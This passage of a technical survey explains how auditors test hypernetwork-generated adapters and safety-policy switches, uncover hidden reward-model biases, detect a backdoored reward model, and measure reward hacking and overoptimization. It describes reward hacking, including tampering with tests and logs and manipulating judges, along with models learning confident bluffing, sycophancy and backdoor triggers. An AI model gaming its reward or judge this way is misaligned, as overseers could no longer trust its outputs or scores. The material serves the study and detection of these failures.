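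Derehag examined the questions that the target answered correctly with the text but wrongly with the adapter. In 46% of these cases, the wrong answer matched the right answer to another question about the same passage. The adapter had apparently transferred the facts without reliably preserving which fact answers which question. The figure was 10% for the target with no adapter, but that model had never seen the passage, so this is not a true chance rate for a model that had.

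These errors are fluent and on topic, and all of them would pass an automated check that the answer appears somewhere in the document. Derehag also fitted adapters to individual passages by ordinary training on generated questions. Accuracy rose nearly to the teacher's level on answers that those questions covered, but fell on answers they didn't cover. A test that draws its questions from the same generator as the training data would show only the improvement.

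Combining documents causes much larger losses. Derehag summed the adapters of eight documents, only one of which contained the answer. F1 was .198, compared with .740 for the relevant adapter alone and .870 with all the text in context. Dividing each adapter by √8 raised F1 only to .301. When the documents are in the prompt, the target's attention can largely ignore the irrelevant ones, but a summed adapter applies all of them to every question. Summing dozens of adapters worked well in the hidden-number test, probably because the filler contained nothing that could compete with the number and because the hypernetwork had trained on that same task.

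Summing adapters can be worse than using none. In a test of memory about users, Derehag gave Qwen3-4B four-option multiple-choice questions, along with excerpts from earlier conversations as text. Accuracy was 37.6% with the excerpts alone and 39.0% with a summary of the user's history added as text. Compiling the summary into one adapter gave 39.1%, but compiling its entries separately and summing them gave 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The single adapter matched the text summary, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the text summary raised accuracy by only 1.4 points.

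Other work on personalization is more encouraging. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* reports that a hypernetwork that turns a user's profile into adapter weights generalizes well to out-of-distribution users. But that system maps a whole profile to one set of weights, so testing it on new users wouldn't expose the problem with sums.

### Edits too weak to change the answer

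A document may also contradict something the target already believes. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, tested Doc-to-LoRA on 194 such conflicts, including a document that moves the capital of the United Kingdom to Birmingham. They describe the outcome as a contest between two margins. The prior margin is how much higher the unedited target scores the old answer than the new one. The adapter margin is how far the adapter shifts that comparison toward the new answer. The document wins if

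adapter margin > prior margin.

If the adapter margin is 4, the target gives the document's answer when the prior margin is 3, but keeps its pretrained answer when the prior margin is 6. Doc-to-LoRA's training doesn't reward larger shifts for better-established facts, so Cheng and colleagues argue that the adapter margin stays about the same while the prior margin grows with how often a fact appeared in the target's pretraining data.

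When conflicts were sorted by the probability that the unedited Gemma-2-2B gave to the old answer, the adapter succeeded on 68% of the questions with the weakest priors and 16% of those with the strongest. Mistral-7B showed less of a gradient, with success rates of 55%, 59%, 58% and 19% from weakest prior to strongest, though the last group had only 16 questions. On wholly invented facts, which contradict nothing, Mistral got 88% right. Its success rate of below 60% even against weak priors suggests that something besides the size of the margin is causing failures.

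If the edit is too weak, developers can amplify it. When the unedited target gave a confident answer, the researchers multiplied the adapter by up to 2 in the layers where it was largest. On the best-established facts, this raised Gemma's success rate from 46.4% to 71.0%, but it also had side effects. After the target absorbed a document on an unrelated subject, it scored 20.2% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 31.5% for the unedited model. A 26-question test of general knowledge had not detected any damage, with a score of 88.5% before and after. On Mistral, the same procedure slightly raised the TruthfulQA score.

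The researchers restored Gemma's score to 31.2% by skipping the adapter when the question shares no substantial words with the document. The basic version of this rule missed 3 of 20 questions that used abbreviations or synonyms, such as "WHO" for "World Health Organization". But because the rule is written by hand, a person can see why it fails and correct it.

Whether a weak edit counts as a fault depends on what the developers intended. Cheng and colleagues use false documents, and a target model that resists them is arguably behaving well. Amplifying edits would strengthen the effect of a fabricated claim as much as that of a corrected price list.

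The target's prompt may also contradict the edit. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar hypernetwork called SHINE on 3,268 questions where the prompt, the adapter and the target's own knowledge all gave different answers. The target followed the prompt 57% of the time, the adapter 27% and its own knowledge 9%. These proportions barely changed when the researchers swapped the statements in the prompt and the adapter, so the preference depended mostly on where the information was placed and much less on its content. An edit can therefore pass every test with neutral prompts and still fail when the prompt contradicts it.

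### When the edit is a safety policy

Failures matter more when the adapter carries a rule about harmful requests. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a system meant to let a company switch safety policies on and off for different users without training a separate model for each combination. A frozen model turns each written policy into an embedding, and trainable attention layers combine the embeddings of the policies that are switched on. A generator network then produces one LoRA adapter from the result and applies it at every layer of the target model.

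For the training data, the target model answered harmful prompts with all of the policies in its context, all but the relevant one, only the relevant one, or none. The hypernetwork then learned to reproduce these answers from the matching switch settings, without any policy text in the prompt. A guard classifier rated 97.6% of the 7-billion-parameter target's responses safe when the adapter was used with every policy switched on, compared with 80.0% without the adapter and 93.6% with the policies in the prompt.

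The masking test switches policies off and checks whether the target stops reasoning about them. Pathmanathan and Huang did this for pairs of policies. The training data included no examples with exactly two policies switched off. A GPT model counted how many reasoning traces explicitly discussed each policy (the paper names GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4o in another). These are the counts for the 7B model:

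| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Every policy's count fell when that policy was off, so the switches carry over to new pairs, but they only partly suppress each policy. With the policy on sexual content off, the target still discussed it in about two-thirds as many traces as before. Switching off privacy and sexual content also raised the count for misinformation, which was still on, by 35%. On the 1.5B model, the same setting lowered it by 20%. Removing the two policies from the prompt of the unmodified 7B model lowered the misinformation count by 37%, so such side effects aren't unique to the hypernetwork.

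Counts of how often the target reasons about a policy also don't always match the safety of its answers. With the policy on sexual content turned off, the target reasoned about that policy less but kept refusing, which Pathmanathan and Huang attribute to the original model's safety training. An auditor who looked only at the answers would have concluded that turning the policy off had no effect. An auditor could also credit an adapter with refusals that the target would have made anyway.

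Eight policies allow 2⁸ = 256 switch settings, and the test leaves most of them uncovered. The training recipe covers 18 (all on, all off, eight with one off and eight with one on), and the test of new combinations adds three pairs, all drawn from the same three policies. For those pairs, the researchers reported counts for the reasoning but not how safe the answers were. All the prompts were harmful, so the test would not have caught an adapter that made the target refuse harmless requests.

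The biggest gap is that the hypernetwork never had to handle a policy absent from its training. Each policy had a single fixed wording, so the hypernetwork could have learned to treat the embeddings as eight labels, regardless of what the policies require. An auditor could easily check this by paraphrasing a policy, which should change nothing, and then reversing one of its clauses, which should change a lot. A prompt that contradicts the policy is also worth testing, because SHINE's target model often followed the prompt over the adapter.

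### What to hold out

A test suite for a hypernetwork should hold out at least four kinds of input:

- **Requests.** These should come from a different source than the training requests, since a random sample from the same list gives only a mild test. Running the same requests through plain prompting shows whether the new set is simply harder.
- **Combinations.** Eight policies form only 28 pairs, so an auditor can test them all. For summed adapters, the test should use as many documents as the deployed system will.
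- **Languages.** The suite should measure relevance and fluency in each language as well as the requested change.
- **Targets.** Hypernetworks usually come with a particular target, so the auditor has to repeat the tests for each pair. Cheng and colleagues found that the adapters for a Qwen model were about a quarter the size of those for Gemma, and needed a larger boost for a similar effect.

The same four categories apply to guard classifiers and reward models if we group the content they classify or score instead of requests. The categories are less useful for learned optimizers, where run length and network size matter more.

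Even a thorough test of the requested change reveals little about the edit's other effects. An adapter changes a layer's output for activation h from Wh to Wh + αABh. The extra term is zero only if Bh = 0, meaning that h is at right angles to every row of B. Activations from unrelated questions will rarely meet that condition exactly, so the adapter nearly always changes the layer's output for them a little. A steering vector shifts every activation it is added to. Training does not necessarily discourage these changes. Doc-to-LoRA's loss uses only questions about the document, and HyperSteer's uses only answers that should show the requested behavior.

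The auditor therefore needs to compare the edited and unedited targets on questions unrelated to the edit. A useful control is an edit generated from material irrelevant to the questions. Cheng and colleagues gave passages on subjects such as bonsai and sourdough bread to Doc-to-LoRA, then asked the target 30 questions about well-known facts. The unedited target gave the established answer to 24 of them, and the edited one to 21. With only 30 questions, that difference could be chance. Reliably detecting a drop of that size, from 80% to 70%, takes about 300 questions for each version of the target.

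## How can the hidden preferences of a reward model be found?

A reward model's score doesn't show which feature of the answer led to it. To find out, auditors can test for suspected biases using rewritten answers, summarize the model's choices as written rules, or inspect its activations.

### How length comes to earn a reward

For a prompt x with chosen answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, training minimizes −ln σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. This loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever feature of the answers produces the difference.

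Suppose that raters always choose the better answer and don't care about length, but the better answer is longer in 600 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model that could detect length but not quality would minimize its loss by giving the longer answer a bonus b with σ(b) = 0.6, so b = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. It would wrongly predict that raters prefer a padded answer to the same answer without padding 60% of the time. Real reward models also detect some quality, which shrinks the bonus, but they still reward length as long as it carries information about quality that they otherwise miss.

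The simplest audit checks whether a reward model's scores correlate with answer length, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures in characters. A correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better. A stronger test compares answers that differ in length but not in correctness.

### Measuring suspected biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

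For length, the researchers used grade-school math problems. They paired an incorrect answer, averaging 184 words, with a correct one of either 171 words or, after padding, 477 words. For hedging, they began the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure". For sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, padded correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sided with the user's error |
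|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of similar length, so its 83.7% on padded answers mostly reflects a preference for length. The four newer models instead penalize length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected. The language model that padded the answers could also have made them worse in other ways, which might explain some of the penalty.

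Skywork-Llama-8B shows why correlations can mislead. The scores it gave on RewardBench 2 rose with response length (correlation 0.27), but in the controlled test, padding lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. The two tests cover different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

The newer models also preferred confident wording even when the answer was wrong. Given two versions of the same wrong answer to a general-knowledge question, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version only 2.4% of the time. Training a target against this model would give it little incentive to express doubt.

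Fein and colleagues also report two previously undescribed biases in reward models. When a question listed several possible answers, the DeBERTa model favored the last option and the others favored the first, so the order of the list affected accuracy. Scores also depended on whether a text resembled the typical output of particular language models. This correlation averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked answers.

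To see which biases they could remove, the researchers averaged the reward model's activations for padded answers and for concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p, and replacing each activation h with h − (p·h)p removes its component along p. This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for sycophancy because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues warn that removing a single direction can redirect a bias instead of eliminating it.

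A measurable bias may do little harm. When the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to new math problems, removing the length direction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. But that test involved no training, and a target model trained against the reward model could learn to exploit the bias much more.

All of these tests start from a bias that someone has already thought of. Most repairs do too, since methods that edit a reward model usually require developers to specify the bias in advance (*BiasReducer*, 2026).

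### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated the search for candidates. They define an attribute A as any feature of a text that someone can describe in words, such as ending with "Hope this helps!", and measure two quantities on pairs of answers that differ only in that attribute:

R(A) = average of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)]

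J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A

The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model favors it but the judge does not. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people. The search has four steps:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the scored answers and proposes attributes that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores it sees, so that it looks for traits of apparently bad answers.
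3. A rewriting model adds each attribute to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The researchers then compute R(A) and J(A).
4. The attributes with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A) survive. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the process returns to step 3.

After five rounds, the researchers tested the surviving attributes more strictly, using new prompts and three different rewriting models. They then removed duplicates and any attributes that people might reasonably want.

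The search on Skywork-V2-8B (called Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above) covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The researchers were most surprised to find that the reward model favored triple spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search arrived at this attribute in stages:

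| Stage | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal from word to word | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces wherever there should be one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

None of the sampled answers had triple spaces. The line of attributes began with one answer with a typo, and it survived two rounds even though the reward model was still penalizing its attributes. An R(A) of 0.41 is as large as the length bonus in the invented example, and is enough to turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 60%.

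A more worrying result came from prompts about events that never happened. One attribute the search found was quoting a named official without a source. The researchers suspected a broader bias, so they wrote their own attribute: specific, made-up details about the event that are not obviously wrong. Its R(A) was 2.52, a score gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of 93%, but the judge preferred the fabricated version in only 16% of pairs. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the same model penalized answers for admitting doubt.

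The model's preferences also varied by topic. On a broad mix of prompts, it favored only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists, which an auditor who tested only the broad mix would have missed.

### What the search misses

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model to estimate how often the search overlooks one. They adjusted the model's scores to favor answers that began with words like "Sure", contained section headers, or contained lists, and added random noise. The language model in step 2 could propose the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the attribute, and worse when nearly all or nearly none did. Each condition had only ten trials, so the results support these trends but not a precise detection rate.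 The experiment also covered only the first round of proposals, although later rounds can propose attributes that no sampled answer contains.

Those later rounds seem to help. With the total number of candidates fixed at 320, five rounds found more and stronger biases than three rounds, and three did better than one. But the researchers ran each version only once.

The choice of judge also limits the method. Wang and colleagues expect that any sufficiently capable and aligned judge would work, which is plausible for detecting a preference for triple spaces. But the method finds only disagreements between the reward model and the judge, so it misses any bias they share. Language models used as judges may well share some biases with reward models, including a preference for confident prose.

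Comparing a reward model's scores with those of other reward models can help reveal a hidden preference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a swap test on a reward model suspected of favoring the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote similar answers with and without the word. The suspect model gave the higher score to the answer with the keyword 76.9% of the time, while four external reward models more often gave the higher score to the one without it. This disagreement makes it unlikely that the answers with the keyword were simply better.

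Paired rewrites should also work for guard classifiers, with the probability of blocking in place of the score. They are harder to use on hypernetworks, because the auditor has to rewrite the request and then compare the behavior of two edited targets. They don't apply to learned optimizers, which read gradients instead of text.

### Using the reward model to find its own errors

The search for biases looks for general patterns, but an auditor can also look for individual answers with the wrong score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, built a system called REFORM that uses the reward model to guide this search. An error is a variant y′ of a known answer that still deserves its original label but gets the wrong rank:

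r(x, y′₊) < r(x, y₋)  or  r(x, y₊) < r(x, y′₋)

To find good answers with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model trained to give good answers. At each position, this model suggests its five most likely next tokens, and REFORM picks one that leads to a low score while keeping the text reasonably fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. This method doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which features affect the score.

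In one example, REFORM generated a refusal to help with a cyberattack, and the refusal scored −1.2, while a dataset answer describing such an attack scored 2.1. The refusal had erratic capitals and misspellings, so the low score might partly reflect bad writing. When REFORM considered more than five tokens at each step, it found more bad answers with high scores, but the text became less readable.

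The researchers then added corrected examples to the training data and trained a new reward model. For Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, compared with 340,296 for a rival method that augments the whole dataset. Accuracy on unmodified test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. In the published version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average in tests with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. In the original version, they noted slightly worse results for capital letters.

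REFORM finds answers that a reward model scores wrongly, but it doesn't identify what they have in common. An auditor still has to work that out, perhaps by feeding the answers into a search like the one by Wang and colleagues.

### Distilling a reward model into a rubric

ARGO, the OpenAI method that Sodhi and colleagues used to extract rubrics from reward models, describes all of a model's preferences at once. It searches for a rubric, a set of written grading rules, that makes a language-model judge choose the same answers as the reward model:

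minimize over rubrics: E[ KL( P_RM(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂, given the rubric) ) ]

The objective gives more weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. If the judge's probability is 50%, the divergence is 0.0008 when the reward model's is 52% and 0.49 when it is 95%.

ARGO repeats four steps. First, a language model writes candidate rubrics. Second, a judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs to see how closely the resulting choices match the reward model's. Third, reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics that match well. Finally, the system reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the language model's instructions to reflect what worked.

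Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on ratings from two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for A listed accuracy fourth, after relevance, concrete deliverables and helpfulness. It described a reward model that favored accepting the user's premise and penalized refusing to guess. The rubric for B listed accuracy second and penalized invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

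The contrast is suggestive, and the pattern in A looks like the sycophancy that Fein and colleagues measured. But the two groups also rated different prompts and answers, so the raters may not be the only reason the rubrics differ. Running both reward models on the same pairs would be a better comparison.

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the raters' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in human judgments and is therefore easier to imitate. They don't specify whether they measured the 64% against the raters' choices or the reward model's labels. If they used the raters' choices, some of the gap would come from raters disagreeing with one another.

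### What the rubric leaves out

The rubric agrees with the reward model on 76% of pairs. Random guessing would agree on 50%, so the rubric eliminates only about half of the disagreement left by guessing.

Some of the remainder is probably harmless, because the reward model gives both responses almost the same score in many pairs. Some of it may come from the judge misapplying the rules. ARGO also writes a single rubric for each domain, which can't capture a preference that holds only for certain topics, like the one for lists in how-to guides. And some preferences, like the one for triple spaces, are unlikely to end up in a rubric because nobody would think to write a rule for them.

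The rubric could omit a rare fault with little loss of accuracy, since ignoring a trigger that appears in one pair in 1,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. To look for such faults, an auditor could start with the pairs on which the reward model strongly prefers one answer and the judge picks the other. One such pair where the reward model gives its preferred answer a 95% probability is more worth reading than many where it gives 52%.

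Even rules that match the reward model's choices might not explain them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of why one answer scored higher than another. They added the feature named in the explanation to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. Explanations from GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. A model the researchers trained on the results of such tests did better, but never passed more than 48% of the time. A rubric fitted to many pairs may be more reliable than these explanations of single pairs, but an auditor should still treat each line of it as a hypothesis and measure its R(A) with controlled rewrites.

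### Inspecting the activations

An auditor with access to the reward model's activations can look for preferences that are hard to put into words. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of many features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Researchers can often match a feature to a single concept, which is harder with the original activations.

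In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on four reward models. They changed pairs of answers in ways that shouldn't affect which one people prefer, such as paraphrasing them or appending a stock phrase of praise or warning. For one model, which had a backdoor, they also inserted the known trigger into the prompt.

The changes often reversed the model's choice. On harmlessness data, paraphrases chosen for this purpose reversed 41% of the pairs that Skywork-Llama-8B had originally ranked correctly. The researchers then trained a small classifier to distinguish reversed pairs from ordinary ones, using the difference between the two answers' features. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the original activations:

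| Change to the pair | Accuracy with original activations | Accuracy with sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 50.9% | 94.6% |
| Paraphrases by a language model not used in training | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| Appended phrases | 68.9% | 93.9% |
| Appended phrases with new wording | 54.9% | 83.1% |
| Trigger (backdoored model) | 54.3% | 92.7% |

The sparse features contain a usable signal, though accuracy dropped when the test cases came from a different source than the training cases. The 92.7% result for the trigger was not checked against a different source. The classifier was trained on examples of the same trigger it later had to detect, so the result shows that a detector can recognize a known trigger but doesn't show whether it can discover an unknown one.

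Intervening on the features provides stronger evidence that they matter. When the researchers suppressed the 200 features that the trigger raised most, the backdoored model ranked 95.1% of the triggered pairs correctly. Suppressing 200 random features fixed only 14.1%.

### Which methods could notice a backdoor?

Reward models trained on poisoned preferences have kept near-normal accuracy on clean tests. The backdoored model above ranked 73.9% of clean harmlessness pairs correctly, compared with 53% to 64% for the other three models. Those three were trained differently and are not matched clean controls, but the backdoored model's score would not raise suspicion.

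Hypothesis search would probably miss this backdoor because the trigger is in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues change only the answers. They could extend the method to prompts, but the search would still need partial successes to guide it. It found triple spaces after extra spacing had already raised the score, whereas part of a trigger may not raise it at all. REFORM has a similar weakness because it builds answers from likely tokens and doesn't change the prompt. ARGO would detect the backdoor only if triggered pairs were common enough in its data to affect the rubric's accuracy.

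That leaves internal inspection, which has detected a backdoor, but only when the auditor had triggered examples to learn from. An auditor without such examples could look for features that are almost never active on ordinary text but change the score sharply when they are. It's unclear how well this would work. Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable sparse features that raise the reward and found this less fruitful than their search in plain language.

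False alarms would be a problem even for a detector that worked on unknown triggers. Suppose one pair in 1,000 contains the trigger and the detector is right 92.7% of the time on both triggered and ordinary pairs. It would raise about 73 false alarms for every pair that contained the trigger. An auditor could narrow down the flagged pairs by checking which words activate the suspicious features most, since that method pointed to the trigger in the backdoored model. If the same odd word kept turning up, the auditor could insert it into clean prompts and see whether the reward model's choices reversed.

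## How does reward hacking show itself, and is the controller or the target at fault?

A bias in a reward model or judge does little harm until something optimizes against it, which either the target or the controller can do.

When developers train a target against a reward model r, they adjust the target's weights θ:

maximize over θ: E[ r(x, T(x; θ)) ]

When they train a controller on the score of a judge J, they freeze the target and adjust the controller's weights φ:

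maximize over φ: E[ J(x, T(x; θ, C(c; φ))) ]

In the second case, the controller can exploit the judge's errors by making edits that lead to answers the judge rates too highly, but the target still produces the bad outputs.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) sorts hacks by what the trained model exploits. The model may exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, invent reasoning that isn't checked during scoring, manipulate the judge, or tamper with the tests and logs that the score depends on. The first kind is the most common and the easiest to measure.

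### Optimizing on purpose

An auditor can look for these errors by optimizing outputs for a score while tracking a stronger, independent measure of quality. If the score keeps rising while the independent measure falls, the optimization has reached answers that the score overrates. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the target generates n answers and the auditor keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Increasing n optimizes harder for the score without any training.

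Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

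They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the target's answers before and after. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R, counted from its starting value, followed a simple curve:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,  d = √KL,  R = d(a − bd)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how fast the improvement fades. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), about the same as from picking the best of 147 answers.

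| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these invented constants, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of 4, although its proxy score would be the highest. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the curve's shape using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment at n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new result well.

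Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(a − b ln d), and needed a much larger KL divergence to get the same improvement. An auditor therefore can't base a limit for a training run on the KL divergence at which best-of-n sampling goes wrong. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so the proxy score is a better but still rough guide. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to prevent overoptimization, had about the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

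A gap between the two scores has two possible causes, and the curve helps to tell them apart. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent random noise, then on average only this fraction of any gain in the proxy score is real:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the true value and the noise have equal variances, half of the gain in the proxy score is real. The true value grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, at least if true values follow a bell curve and the noise either follows one too or is narrowly bounded. A decline in true value suggests a worse problem, such as a proxy score that systematically favors a kind of bad answer.

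*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It adds the amount of training data to the formula. Performance grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimization gains nothing, and adding data raises that limit very slowly. For a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons, doubling ln M would take 100 million comparisons.

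In these experiments the gold score is correct by definition, but a real auditor has to find a measure that doesn't share the reward model's biases. For mathematics, checking the final answer is enough. For open-ended advice, the auditor might need expert raters, who would have to rate the optimized answers because ratings of ordinary answers are weak evidence about the unusual ones that optimization produces.

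### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Early evidence suggested that subtracting a bias from the score after an audit finds it might not be enough to prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the target directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction changed how win rates depended on the KL divergence but did not relieve overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

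Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed what the pressure did instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to favor confident wording. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of the answer. As the penalty rose from zero to 8:

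| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the target stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so an auditor who relied on that test would have concluded that the correction succeeded. Runs without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less clear. The researchers' explanation is that the target could no longer earn reward through length and turned to confidence. But a length penalty also penalizes the extra words needed to express doubt, whatever the reward model prefers. Repeating the runs with a reward model indifferent to confidence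 would help separate the two explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by two questions: did the true quality of the target's answers improve, and did some other irrelevant feature change? They then prove that no benchmark computed on a fixed set of answers can tell the outcomes apart. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Training reaches its mathematical optimum, where each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). The constant β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original target.
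- The benchmark can use the original score, the corrected score, the features of every answer and even its true quality, but only for answers in the fixed set.
- The features are distinct, so that none is just a combination of the others.

Under these assumptions, the same correction to the same reward model can have four different outcomes, one for each of four starting targets, while every such benchmark gives identical results in all four cases.

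In an invented example, a reward model scores an answer by its quality, plus one point if it is padded and one point if it sounds confident. The developers remove exactly the point for padding.

| Kind of answer | Quality | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, partly right | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Concise, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Concise, confident bluff | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Concise, wrong, plain in tone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

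Now take four targets that give padded answers half the time before training but differ in what they write otherwise. With β = 1, training against each version of the reward model gives these results:

| The target's other answers | Quality, original → corrected | Share of bluffs, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0% → 0% | Success |
| 40% right, 10% bluffs | 0.61 → 0.69 | 8% → 12% | Improvement with a side effect |
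| 50% bluffs | 0.31 → 0.19 | 38% → 62% | Bias substitution |
| 50% wrong, plain in tone | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0% → 0% | Overcorrection |

The correction shifts probability from padded answers to whatever else the target tends to write. Even a carefully labeled benchmark contains no information about what the target tends to write instead.

This is an existence proof, so it doesn't establish how often real corrections fail, and the evidence on that is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One of them cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models penalized length after the correction, and in three of them the penalty was stronger than the original bias. In one case, choosing answers with the corrected reward model lowered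 accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution.

A second, more encouraging theorem shows that an auditor can distinguish the outcomes by optimizing against both versions of the reward model and comparing the resulting answers, provided the auditor can measure true quality and knows which irrelevant features to track. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting targets from different families and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A clean result applies only to the tracked features.

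The choice of features isn't obvious in advance. In 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong, answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training runs, although this difference suggests that a length penalty might encourage it.

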